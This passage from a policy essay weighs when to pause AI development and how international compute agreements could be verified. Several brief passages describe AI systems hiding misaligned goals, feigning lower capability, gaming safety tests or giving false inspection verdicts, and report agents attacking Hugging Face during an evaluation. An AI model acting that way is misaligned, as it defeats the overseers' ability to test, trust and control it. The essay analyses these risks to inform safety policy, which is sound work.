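Most of these pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which a subphase ends and progress slows. Their lengths depend heavily on how long Bostrom assumes each subphase lasts. If progress of 70 per cent a year continued instead of stopping after 3.6 months, then judging by his constant-rate tables, the best pause from a starting risk of 50 per cent would last between 1.6 and 3.6 years and leave a risk of between 1 and 4 per cent.

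With his chosen subphases, the risk is still about 26 per cent when the 1.3-year pause in the first row ends. Another year of waiting would lower it by only 1.3 percentage points, while about 2.5 per cent of existing people would die of ordinary causes. The model also discounts later benefits. A government that followed the model would have to announce the end of the pause while researchers still expected a one in four chance of human extinction.

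The results are even less cautious when people can also choose how quickly AGI arrives. If AGI is five years away, safety improves by 5 per cent a year and the initial risk is 50 per cent, the best plan is to skip the five years, reach AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Calculated from the model's parameters, the risk at launch is about 26 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if AGI arrives on its original schedule. Existing people accept the additional risk because about 12 per cent of them would otherwise die during those five years.

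This conclusion supports a late pause, but it also supports racing to the point where the pause should begin. Someone could accept the late pause and reject the racing, because racing makes sense only if the pause is very likely to follow. In the model the pause always follows, because one decision-maker controls both dates.

The best length for a pause also depends on the ordinary death rate. If that rate doubled after AGI arrived, perhaps because weaker AI systems had spread the ability to make biological weapons, the best pause in the first row for a 20 per cent risk would fall from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. If new medicine instead reduced the death rate without AGI to 1 in 1,400, the best pause for a 50 per cent risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if people also discounted the future by only 1.5 per cent a year. Medical progress from AI short of AGI would therefore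 make a long pause easier to justify, although Bostrom expects clinical trials and the slow spread of new treatments to limit this effect at first.

### Tests that turn a date into a policy

Nobody will know exactly how large the risk is when AGI arrives. In the last version of the model, the risk at that point may be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, all equally likely. Researchers run a test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another 20 per cent. A system with a risk of r fails the test with probability r, so very dangerous systems usually fail and fairly safe ones usually pass.

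The seven possible risks initially average 50 per cent, and safety work reduces the average to 40 per cent by the time of the first test. The estimated risk then falls to about 24 per cent if the system passes, or rises to about 64 per cent if it fails. Decision-makers can launch early after good results and keep working after bad ones, instead of fixing the date in advance.

When AGI is available immediately and progress in Phase 2c is 5 per cent a year, the expected wait with testing is 1.4 years for a system with a true initial risk of 1 per cent, 4.9 years for one at 50 per cent and 8.9 years for one at 99 per cent. Compared with the best fixed date, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.05 years after AGI and reduces the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. With faster progress in Phase 2c, testing makes the average launch earlier, at 4.2 years after AGI instead of 6.3,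 and increases the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. The expected benefit to existing people rises by around 3 per cent in both cases.

Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on them. Adner and Levinthal found this problem in firms that meant to abandon failing projects. Another problem is that an AI system may behave well because it is being tested.

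In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says this worries him because a capable AI agent with the wrong goals might realise that it has them and hide them until it no longer needs to. If such a system always passed, a pass would provide no information. In the example above, decision-makers would believe the risk was 24 per cent when it was still 40, and would be more inclined to launch.

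### Whose lives count

All these results count only the interests of people who are already alive. Bostrom calls this a person-affecting perspective, and leaves future generations for later work. An impersonal perspective would also give weight to everyone who might exist in future.

The length of the wait depends heavily on which hazard of waiting a model includes. The 2021 deployment model used the hazard of human extinction from other causes, and gave a wait of about 30 years for a 20 per cent risk that fell by 10 per cent a year. Bostrom's simple timing model, with the same starting risk and the same progress, gives a wait of eight months. Its hazard is the ordinary death of individuals, at 2.5 per cent a year, which it treats as a loss that no future generation can make up for.

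Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the restriction lets Bostrom argue for reckless haste and then, if someone complains, say that he was only exploring one perspective. He also argues that the model misrepresents existing people because it counts their well-being but mostly leaves out their other preferences, including any wish for humanity to continue. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

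Haggstrom also calls the paper's silence on public consent "shockingly elitist". He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, but he doesn't demand unanimity, since that would amount to a permanent ban.

Bostrom can answer part of this. He writes that his paper does not by itself support any particular policy. He also argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because an old person may prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, while a young person may prefer an earlier one for the sake of a grandparent. This is reasonable for relatives who are alive now, but it does not cover concern for descendants not yet born, which Haggstrom says he has.

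Readers had a similar argument in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One critic was confident that almost all politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, whereas it would be a very small loss under the model. Another commenter replied that the way most people save, vote and have children shows only weak concern for the distant future. A third suggested a compromise in which the model would still count only existing people but would include their wish for humanity to survive. That would lengthen the waits by an amount that depends on how strong the wish is.

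Carlsmith accepts that delay would harm people alive today but still favours considerable restraint, at least for a civilisation wiser and better coordinated than ours. In his view, people who agree that humanity would need a major slowdown to survive some realistic scenarios, yet oppose any slowdown, are in effect planning to die in those scenarios. He would start by "building the brakes", so that people could stop if they found stronger evidence of danger. The tables are consistent with this, since almost all of them include some pause after AGI, which someone must be able to impose.

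### Could AI researchers finish in time?

"AI for AI safety" is Carlsmith's term for using AI labour to make AI development safer. The labour could go into alignment, risk evaluation or efforts to restrain AI development. He describes a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI systems can help greatly with this work but cannot yet overpower their developers. The ideal pause would begin once AI had entered this range and keep it there.

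A pause is important to this plan because AI might otherwise pass through the sweet spot very quickly. If that took six months and a government needed a year to impose a pause, the pause would start too late. The government could start preparing before the sweet spot, but it would still have to recognise the upper end in time. This could be difficult, because an AI system capable of overpowering its developers might have good reason to appear less capable.

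Kokotajlo's team proposes a version of this plan in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal that each can verify. Rodriguez and Cox describe how the two countries slow AI research and then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is better than top human experts but not yet superintelligent. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment by then.

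Kokotajlo doubts that a decade would be enough if humans did all the research. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking at 100 times human speed, could solve the problem in a few years. This depends heavily on the researchers being aligned, and people would first have to make human-level AI researchers trustworthy without relying on them.

He is also much less optimistic than Bostrom about short pauses, and says that hardly any deep problem in history has been solved in three months. Developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and restart some training runs with a different design. Making a system safe may also require extra time or computing power.

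Phase 2a lasts only a little longer than three months, so Bostrom and Kokotajlo directly disagree about how quickly researchers can make progress once they have the real system. But Kokotajlo is asking how long it would take to solve the problem, while Bostrom's parameters remove only about 30 per cent of the risk in Phase 2a, which for existing people is often enough to justify a launch. Neither answer is reassuring for a reader who wants the risk below 1 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, the first scenario in the table would take about 155 years to get there, because the risk falls by only 2 per cent a year after Phase 2c.

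AI may also help more with some kinds of safety work than with others. Developers can most easily train AI systems on tasks where they can collect large amounts of data or check the answer quickly, such as coding and mathematics. Parts of alignment are like this. For example, a researcher can measure whether a new training method makes a model break fewer rules. Arguments about what values a superintelligent system should have are much harder to check, as are arguments about whether a safety technique will still work on a system far more capable than any in existence.

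In these fields, AI might even slow people down by producing convincing but bad arguments, or by telling researchers that their mistaken ideas are good. But philosophy and strategy need no physical experiments, so progress could be faster than in most sciences if AI systems became good at them. The tenfold guess could therefore be roughly right for one part of the safety problem and far too high for another, and a pause would have to last long enough for the slowest essential part.

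### Waiting for a trigger

A conditional pause is one way to delay a pause while deciding in advance what would trigger it. A 2023 proposal for this approach recommended regulations that would require a developer to stop improving its system once tests showed a certain level of danger. The developer could continue only after showing that the harm would not occur.

One example of a trigger was an AI system's ability to copy itself and operate without human help. The developer would have to stop if the system could do 80 per cent of the necessary subtasks with 80 per cent reliability. This threshold leaves a margin for error because a system that can do most of the subtasks may still be unable to complete the whole task.

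Pausing later gives safety researchers more powerful models to study than an immediate halt would. It is also likely to have broader political support, because most people can agree that nobody should build a system that tests show to be very dangerous, and companies don't have to give up anything they are already doing. The pause might also last longer, since the evidence of danger would by then be easier for the public to see.

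A conditional pause takes longer to explain and is easier to game. A company could train its model to score lower on the official tests without making it any safer. A badly chosen threshold could also let a dangerous system through. Regulators can reduce that risk by setting the threshold low, but a very low threshold would start the pause when AI is less able to help with the research.

A trigger also requires an international agreement, and even narrow arms control treaties between two countries have taken three or four years to negotiate. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028. If governments began talks at the end of 2026 and finished in three years, the agreement would come about a year after that date. They could avoid this delay by negotiating now, with the treaty taking effect only when AI reaches the threshold.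 Plan A partly avoids it by slowing development well before the pause.

### Why a late pause may be harder to start

An AI system good enough to speed up safety research can also speed up capability research. It may help more with capabilities, because improvements there are easier to measure. This doesn't matter much during a pause that everyone obeys, since capability research has stopped, but it matters a great deal before the pause starts. If AI made capability research ten times as fast, a three-month delay in imposing a pause would allow as much progress as two and a half years would at today's pace.

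More capable AI would also make cheating on a pause easier. If one person with a recent AI model could do a project that once needed a team of specialists, inspectors would have fewer people to watch and fewer potential whistleblowers to hear from. Better verification might offset this, but only if it improved as quickly as the ability to evade it.

The commercial temptation to continue would also be near its peak. A company with AI that could do most human work would expect huge profits from the next model. It would certainly lose money by stopping, whereas the risk from continuing would be uncertain and would fall largely on everyone else, so managers could easily persuade themselves that the risk was small. This is a particular problem if a company plans to build up a lead over its competitors and use it to pause at the last moment, since nobody outside the company can require it to keep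 to the plan.

Plan A shows how a pause might reduce this temptation. In the scenario, the countries stop making AI more capable but keep using what they have. GDP grows by about 85 per cent in one year in the early 2030s, and the countries eventually limit growth to one doubling a year. Companies and citizens would keep the benefits of expert-level AI during the pause, though they would give up whatever superintelligence could add. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of something like Plan A happening at only 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it happened, he thinks there would be about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

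A late pause could also begin after the danger has started. In Bostrom's models, AI can cause extinction only when people launch it. The version in which the ordinary death rate rises after AGI arrives comes closest to including an earlier danger. But researchers cannot test an AGI-ready system without running it, and the company that built it may want to use it on other internal projects. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. They were far from being able to disempower humanity, but the incident shows that holding back a launch does not remove every danger from a system that is already running.

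Adding this danger to the model would make waiting in Phase 2 more hazardous and so shorten the best pause. This applies only to a pause that starts after AGI exists. An earlier pause, with systems too weak to escape or do serious damage, would avoid the hazard but also miss the windfall. Whether it is better to pause just before AGI or just after depends on how much less useful the weaker system is to safety researchers. Bostrom's Phase 1 has only one rate of progress, so it cannot represent a weaker system that already provides much of the benefit.

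A late pause also starts with more hardware in the world, and the stock may keep growing during the pause. If the agreement then collapsed, developers could race ahead with ten or a hundred times as much compute as when it began, according to Kokotajlo. Plan A proposes that the countries destroy any data centres built after the deal if it breaks down. Governments would have to trust each other to do this just when their agreement had failed, unless they had designed the data centres so that either side could disable them.

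The late pause that depends least on others is one in which the leading company uses up its lead. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive, but he thinks the leading companies are only a few months apart. A four-month lead would cover all of Phase 2a, the most productive part of his pause, but would end before most of Phase 2b. If the United States and China were level, neither would have a lead to use. He suggests they could instead agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

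Some people, including the researcher Katja Grace, would pause as soon as possible. The choice between pausing now and pausing later matters most if there will be only one pause. Bostrom warns that people may find an early pause pointless and then refuse a later one when it would do more good. The advocate who made the tenfold guess thinks that pausing shortly after GPT-4's release in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing useful.

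But an early pause could also set a precedent and leave behind trained inspectors, working procedures and safer AI systems to help with later research. Whether it made the next pause easier would depend largely on what researchers achieved during it. If the early pause were short and had a few specific goals, such as testing how to monitor a data centre or finding out why a model hid its behaviour, people could judge it by whether it met them. An open-ended pause with no visible results might use up the political support that a later one would need.

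## Verification and monitoring with the help of AI

More capable AI would make it easier to cheat on a pause, but it could also help inspectors. Whether it helps them enough depends on which parts of verification are difficult.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, contains a draft treaty that gives an idea of what inspectors would have to check. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. (The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many.) Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At normal efficiency, that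 many would take roughly one to three weeks to reach the approval threshold and two to five years to reach the banned level.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the job of checking such a rule into four claims that inspectors have to confirm:

- Operators describe their computing work accurately.
- The work they describe obeys the rule.
- Known data centres do no undeclared work.
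- There are no hidden data centres.

A cheater will falsify whichever claim the inspectors are worst at checking, so the verification system is only about as reliable as its weakest part.

### Finding the data centres

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) lists ten methods for checking whether countries comply with such agreements. A country can use five of them without the permission of the country it suspects: satellites and other remote sensing, electricity monitoring, customs records, financial records and whistleblowers. Three more require inspectors to enter data centres, chip factories or developers' offices, and the last two require special features in the chips. Governments have long used the first five for other purposes, so the uncertainty is about how small a data centre they can find with them.

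According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Data centres of this size need large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on other buildings. A data centre with 1,000 H100s often has air-cooled equipment that is harder to distinguish from an ordinary building's. A 12-metre container can hold 100 H100s with no noticeable cooling outside.

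Electricity records also become less useful for finding data centres as the data centres get smaller. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as the smallest of these.

The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not completely rule out even a site with 100,000 H100s, although such a site would be difficult to conceal.

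Sales records give a rough upper limit on how many AI chips could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace all but around a million of the rest. Tracing a chip to its owner does not establish where it is, though. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15 per cent of the chips.

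Detecting large AI projects by satellite is likely to get harder as algorithms improve. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would, in a little over two years, need few enough to fit in a building that satellites might miss. More efficient chips would make this happen sooner.

### Counting and tracking the chips

If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they only have to search for hidden chips once, when the agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is already technically possible because few factories are involved. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, for example. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

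Tracking also remains useful as dangerous systems need fewer chips. The main exception would be if simpler chips eventually became enough, since someone could make those in a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect this in the next few years.

MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods, published in March 2026, describes a low-technology option for chips already in data centres. Inspectors would visit, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. They could start almost immediately with current technology if governments let them in.

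A higher-technology option is for chips to report their location. A chip would exchange signals with several servers, and the delays would show roughly how far it was from each one. Chips would need better protection than they have now, because a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to fake a location.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. One is an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a facility. Data centre operators could produce a similar list of chips, servers and cooling systems, but Krawec rates the feasibility of this as low for now because no international body can require them to do it.

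### Establishing what the chips are doing

Most chips that run AI models can also train them, so inspectors who have found and counted the chips still need to know how the owner is using them. Large training runs need very fast connections between chips, so inspectors could limit the speed of those connections. They could also watch for the recognisable patterns of power use and network traffic that large training runs produce. MIRI warns that indirect signs like these are hard to rely on when the operator is trying to deceive inspectors, especially as developers get better at spreading training over many sites.

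Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. In principle, each could verify an agreement on its own, so using several would protect against the failure of one.

| Layer | How it would work | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips run only approved software and keep logs for confidential analysis | Existing versions are probably hackable, and governments may distrust the supplier |
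| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Researchers still have to work out how to prove from the traffic that nothing else ran |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, which should match the declared total | Engineers have yet to develop suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted computers for the analysis |
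| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected, private channels | Success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people can lie without being detected |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

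Governments could set up the last three layers with little preparation. Baker and colleagues give no date for the first three, which they think operators could probably get around until much more research is done.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., July 2025) concludes that verifying rules on AI in data centres appeared possible "within a few years if serious efforts are made". One of its schemes requires special monitoring hardware in each data centre, plus a shared data centre that both sides have verified and can use for confidential analysis. This is a rough estimate of how long the work would take, so the expected date gets later for as long as nobody does it.

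*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for a verification device that sits on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. For everything that enters or leaves, the device computes a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data. The inspectors keep the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. The inspectors can later pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

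Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. Optical splitters let the operator see every signal that goes to the inspectors and confirm that it contains only hashes. The device also removes places in the traffic where an operator might hide messages, using random numbers that neither side can control.

The device is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building through the cables. It would not stop the work itself, and inspectors would have to watch the site for other ways the results could get out. The device is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

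### Checking a sample

Inspectors don't have to check every record. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspectors check k of them at random, they will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator that has falsified 0.1 per cent of its records. The total number of records does not affect this chance.

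If an operator has a million chips and each produces the same number of records, 0.1 per cent of the records corresponds to 1,000 chips. Inspectors would need 32,000 checks to have the same chance of catching a secret project on 100 chips. Sampling is therefore very good at catching large violations, but the number of checks needed rises in proportion as dangerous projects get smaller.

The formula assumes that inspectors will recognise a false record if they check it. With AI work, they would usually rerun the calculation on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results. But AI systems don't always produce exactly the same output from the same input, so inspectors have to allow for small differences, and a cheat may be able to hide something within that allowance. Researchers are still working on making reruns match more closely.

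When the results don't match, the explanation will often be innocent, such as a faulty meter or a missing log. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, carry out a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks, have the computers switched off temporarily or impose a partial penalty. Interviews are useful at this stage because records can show a discrepancy without showing its cause.

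### Where AI can help

Nuclear inspectors already use AI to sort through evidence. Twice a day, an IAEA system collects news reports, scientific papers, commercial announcements and social media posts about nuclear technology. AI predicts how relevant each item is, and analysts confirm or discard it by hand, which takes them between five minutes and an hour a day. Krawec thinks that independent researchers could build a similar system to monitor AI development fairly soon, since they wouldn't need permission from any government.

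Wasil and colleagues propose using machine learning to search satellite images for data centres, drawing on similar work against nuclear proliferation. More capable AI might also combine weak clues that people might not think to compare, such as a building permit, an electricity bill and a delivery of cooling equipment. This would probably help most with data centres of 1,000 to 10,000 chips, which are hard to recognise but still leave some traces. It would help much less with 100 chips in a container. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether any combination of methods could find sites that small.

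AI might also help check the chips themselves. A chip may contain circuits that are not in its published design and that no update can remove. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Baker and colleagues' list of open problems includes how to compare a scan of a chip's physical layout with the code that describes its design. AI may be good at this because the comparison has a definite right answer. But people would still have to obtain and scan the chips, and some alterations might not show up.

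AI could also speed up engineering verification devices, much of which consists of writing software, designing circuits and testing. Developers could tell AI agents to attack a prototype and fix the weaknesses they find. Manufacturing the devices, installing them in data centres and convincing suspicious governments that they are safe would be harder to speed up. Harack and colleagues estimate that the whole system would take a few years, and most of that time would probably remain even if AI cut the work on a demonstration device from a few months to a few weeks.

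### An AI inspector that reports only a verdict

An AI company will not want a rival government to read its training code, and the rival will not trust the company's description of it. Cryptography can solve this problem when the question is precise. For example, two people can find out which of them is richer without either revealing how much money they have. But it would be very hard to turn a question like "Does this code use a prohibited research method?" into mathematics.

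*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes using an AI model in place of a trusted third party. The two sides agree in advance on the model, its exact instructions, and what can go in and come out. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores its customers' private data safely. The model reads the company's code and database, but can answer only "YES" or "NO".

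The model must be capable and trustworthy and have no memory of earlier inspections, and information may leave only by the agreed route. Shumailov and colleagues thought all of these properties were only partly achievable at the time.

Limiting the model's output to "yes" or "no" protects the company's secrets even if the model tries to leak them, because each answer contains at most one bit of information. Thousands of answers could reveal much more, so a treaty would also have to limit the number of questions.

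In an early test of whether a model was capable enough, the researchers showed Gemini-1.5-Flash a thousand small random networks and asked whether each had been coloured so that no two connected points had the same colour. Its accuracy was 35 per cent. It accepted only 14 per cent of the correct colourings, and about one in six of the colourings it accepted was wrong. A model with these error rates would reject most honest declarations if it were used for inspections.

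Gemini-1.5-Flash is far weaker than current models, so the result is poor evidence of what an AI inspector could do now. But it did better at writing a program to check the colouring. An AI inspector could likewise use ordinary programs for precise questions and its own judgement for vague ones.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, September 2026) presented the first working version of the idea. Duddu and He run language models in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that other software cannot read. The chip can also produce a signed statement of which program it ran. A model could still repeat secrets in its answers, so they also trained the model to resist requests for secrets and added a monitor that rewrites any answer that paraphrases one.

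They tested three uses: answering questions about a confidential document, finding what several private lists have in common, and searching a private database. They report negligible leakage of secrets, and the model's performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. None of the tests involved inspecting an AI developer. The system also requires everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, and Chinese officials would have good reason to object to an inspector that depended on an American company's honesty. The tests did not cover attacks that infer secrets from physical signs like timing.

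The UK AI Security Institute has also run a small trial with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, using chip security features to keep safety evaluations confidential. This is encouraging, but the participants wanted the trial to succeed. Treaty inspectors would have to assume that the operator might be trying to break the system.

The two sides would also have to trust the model. If an American company supplied it, China might suspect that it had been trained to overlook American violations. An open model, which both sides could download and examine, would reduce this suspicion. But a side that wanted to cheat could then test its own copy until it found a way to fool the model, a problem Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge. Each side could instead supply its own model and send people to investigate whenever the two disagreed, although this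 would cause more false alarms.

An AI inspector with goals of its own might also give a false verdict, even if its output were restricted to one word. Using older, well-studied models would reduce this risk but might make the inspector easier to fool.

Violators will have capable AI too, which could help them keep false records consistent. But storing hashes forces the operator to commit to its records before it knows which ones the inspectors will choose, and it cannot change them afterwards. The inspectors can return to the same records years later with better AI, so a government that cheated successfully in 2027 would have to worry about what inspectors might find with a 2029 model.

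### Research that leaves little trace

Baker and colleagues base their system on chips partly because algorithms take up little physical space. A new training method may be a few pages of mathematics and code.

Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit some research, mainly work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. They point out that governments already restrict research in dangerous fields such as nuclear and chemical weapons. Inspectors would have to depend much more on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared go further and would monitor where AI researchers are employed, and Aaron Scher is the lead author of both.

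Chip limits restrict research indirectly, because researchers often have to test an idea at a large scale to find out whether it works. It is unclear how much the limits would slow research. A few good ideas tested on 16 chips could gradually weaken the limit on training. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how much research bans would help, leaving that to future work.

Automation might make some of this research easier to detect, because AI researchers, unlike human ones, need chips to think. A project with a million AI researchers would need large data centres, where inspectors could check what the models were being asked to do. These inspections would cover the kind of research most likely to produce very rapid progress, though they would miss a small human team or a few AI researchers running on a small cluster.

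### Using inspectors when the tools are missing

Governments can often make up for missing technology by allowing inspectors more access. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. Security features in the chips would later take over some of the inspectors' work, allowing more uses of AI with fewer inspections. If inspectors still could not tell what a data centre was doing, they could have it switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable regardless of the state of the other tools.

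A government that wanted an agreement today would therefore have to either give foreign inspectors extensive access to some of its most valuable facilities or turn those facilities off. With better verification tools, it could keep more of them running and reveal less to inspectors. Technical progress would make the agreement easier to accept, even if some form of verification was already possible.

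Political obstacles may prevent an agreement before technical ones do. Koopmanschap and Barten examine only technical feasibility, and note that legal, commercial and sovereignty concerns may matter sooner. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to show compliance can itself threaten a country's security. An AI inspector that reveals only whether a country is complying could reduce this security risk.

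### How arms control treaties have organised inspections

Under a treaty signed in 1987, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the Soviet town of Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares this arrangement with others in an Uppsala University database of 99 ways of verifying compliance with treaties made between 1959 and 2015. It counts 33 treaties in the database, while *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 31.

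The parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral treaty mechanisms (95 per cent), compared with 53 per cent of the 38 multilateral ones. A body created by the treaty carries out the inspections in another 26 per cent of the multilateral mechanisms, and an existing outside body does so in the remaining 21 per cent.

International bodies use remote monitoring, such as permanently installed cameras, eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other. They also conduct nine of the 13 challenge inspections, which one country can request when it suspects another of cheating, although they are responsible for only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms. But all ten clauses that protect satellites and similar surveillance from interference are in bilateral treaties.

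These figures suggest that the United States and China could begin by inspecting each other, without waiting for a new organisation. They would probably need one later if many other countries joined. The figures do not show which arrangements worked best, because they describe what treaties provided for and include only treaties that governments agreed on. Thirteen challenge inspections are also too few to support a strong conclusion.

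Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international body for a treaty with many members. It would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors if it found signs of a violation. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, because countries have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspected country has a powerful ally.

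AI would be harder to inspect than most weapons because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use. The rules for inspecting chemical weapons have changed little since 1997, but AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. Qualified inspectors would also be hard to recruit, since international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

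AI inspectors could partly relieve the staff shortage, and developers could update them faster than an agency can retrain people. But if every government had to examine and approve each new version, updates might take as long as treaty negotiations.

### How much time cheaper monitoring could buy

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how the cost of monitoring affects the length of a pause. In the model, two countries, one six months behind the other, stop advancing AI but continue safety research. Both benefit from the pause, but each is tempted to keep advancing AI in secret. Good enough monitoring deters this, but the countries will pay for it only while it costs less than they gain from cooperating.

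The stock of compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can progress faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later. The leader therefore has less time to discover a secret project and respond, so the countries have to monitor each other more closely to deter one. In Gan's main example, the monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months.

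If AI halved the cost of monitoring, the pause could last 31.8 months, about 13 months longer than it otherwise would. Neither country would have enough reason to start a pause if monitoring cost twice as much. Safety research that both countries carried out and verified would extend the pause to 25.5 months even without cheaper monitoring.

These numbers depend on illustrative assumptions, and Gan does not present them as forecasts, but they raise a problem for Plan A, whose pause lasts five years. Limiting chip production would address the cause more directly than cheaper inspections would, because the time available to respond shrinks only as compute grows.

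Deterrence would be harder between more evenly matched countries. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, so a government that also worried about exposing its secrets would consider the burden greater.

### The cost in surveillance

Strict monitoring could also harm people who have nothing to do with dangerous AI. Baker and colleagues warn that it could expose sensitive information, hold back innovation and concentrate power. Their proposals cover only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, which leaves out most businesses and universities. A limit of 16 chips would affect many more of them. As algorithms improve, governments may want to lower the limit further, and MIRI expects that governments will eventually have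 to reconsider which ordinary processors count as AI hardware.

AI makes surveillance cheaper. If it can read every log from a data centre, it can also read the messages and documents of everyone who works there. A government that once needed thousands of analysts to do this might need very few. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed treaty would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think the current course makes such abuse a greater danger.

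Some safeguards are fairly simple. If a monitoring device can also disable chips, several parties should have to approve any shutdown, so that no single government could shut down another's computers or those of its own critics. The parties could also restrict AI inspectors to agreed questions and deny them access to other information.

No safeguard removes the pressure to monitor smaller and smaller computers. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to hold back a given level of AI capability indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced systems, so that society has time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If society needed more time than expected, governments could slow chip production, at considerable cost.

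## Concentration of compute in a few companies

Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips. A government that wanted to limit how people used those chips could start with these companies, which it already taxes and regulates.

It is easier to hold five owners of compute to a rule than fifty. If each owner independently has a 95 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 77 per cent with five owners but only 8 per cent with fifty. Large owners also keep many of their chips in huge data centres that inspectors can find and visit. A government that can't control an owner directly may still be able to cut off its supply of new chips, because very few firms can make them.

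But with so few owners, each refusal matters more. Google owns about a quarter of the chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and that whole share would be outside the agreement if Google broke the rules. If fifty companies owned equal shares, one company breaking the rules would put only 2 per cent of the chips outside it.

### The chip supply chain

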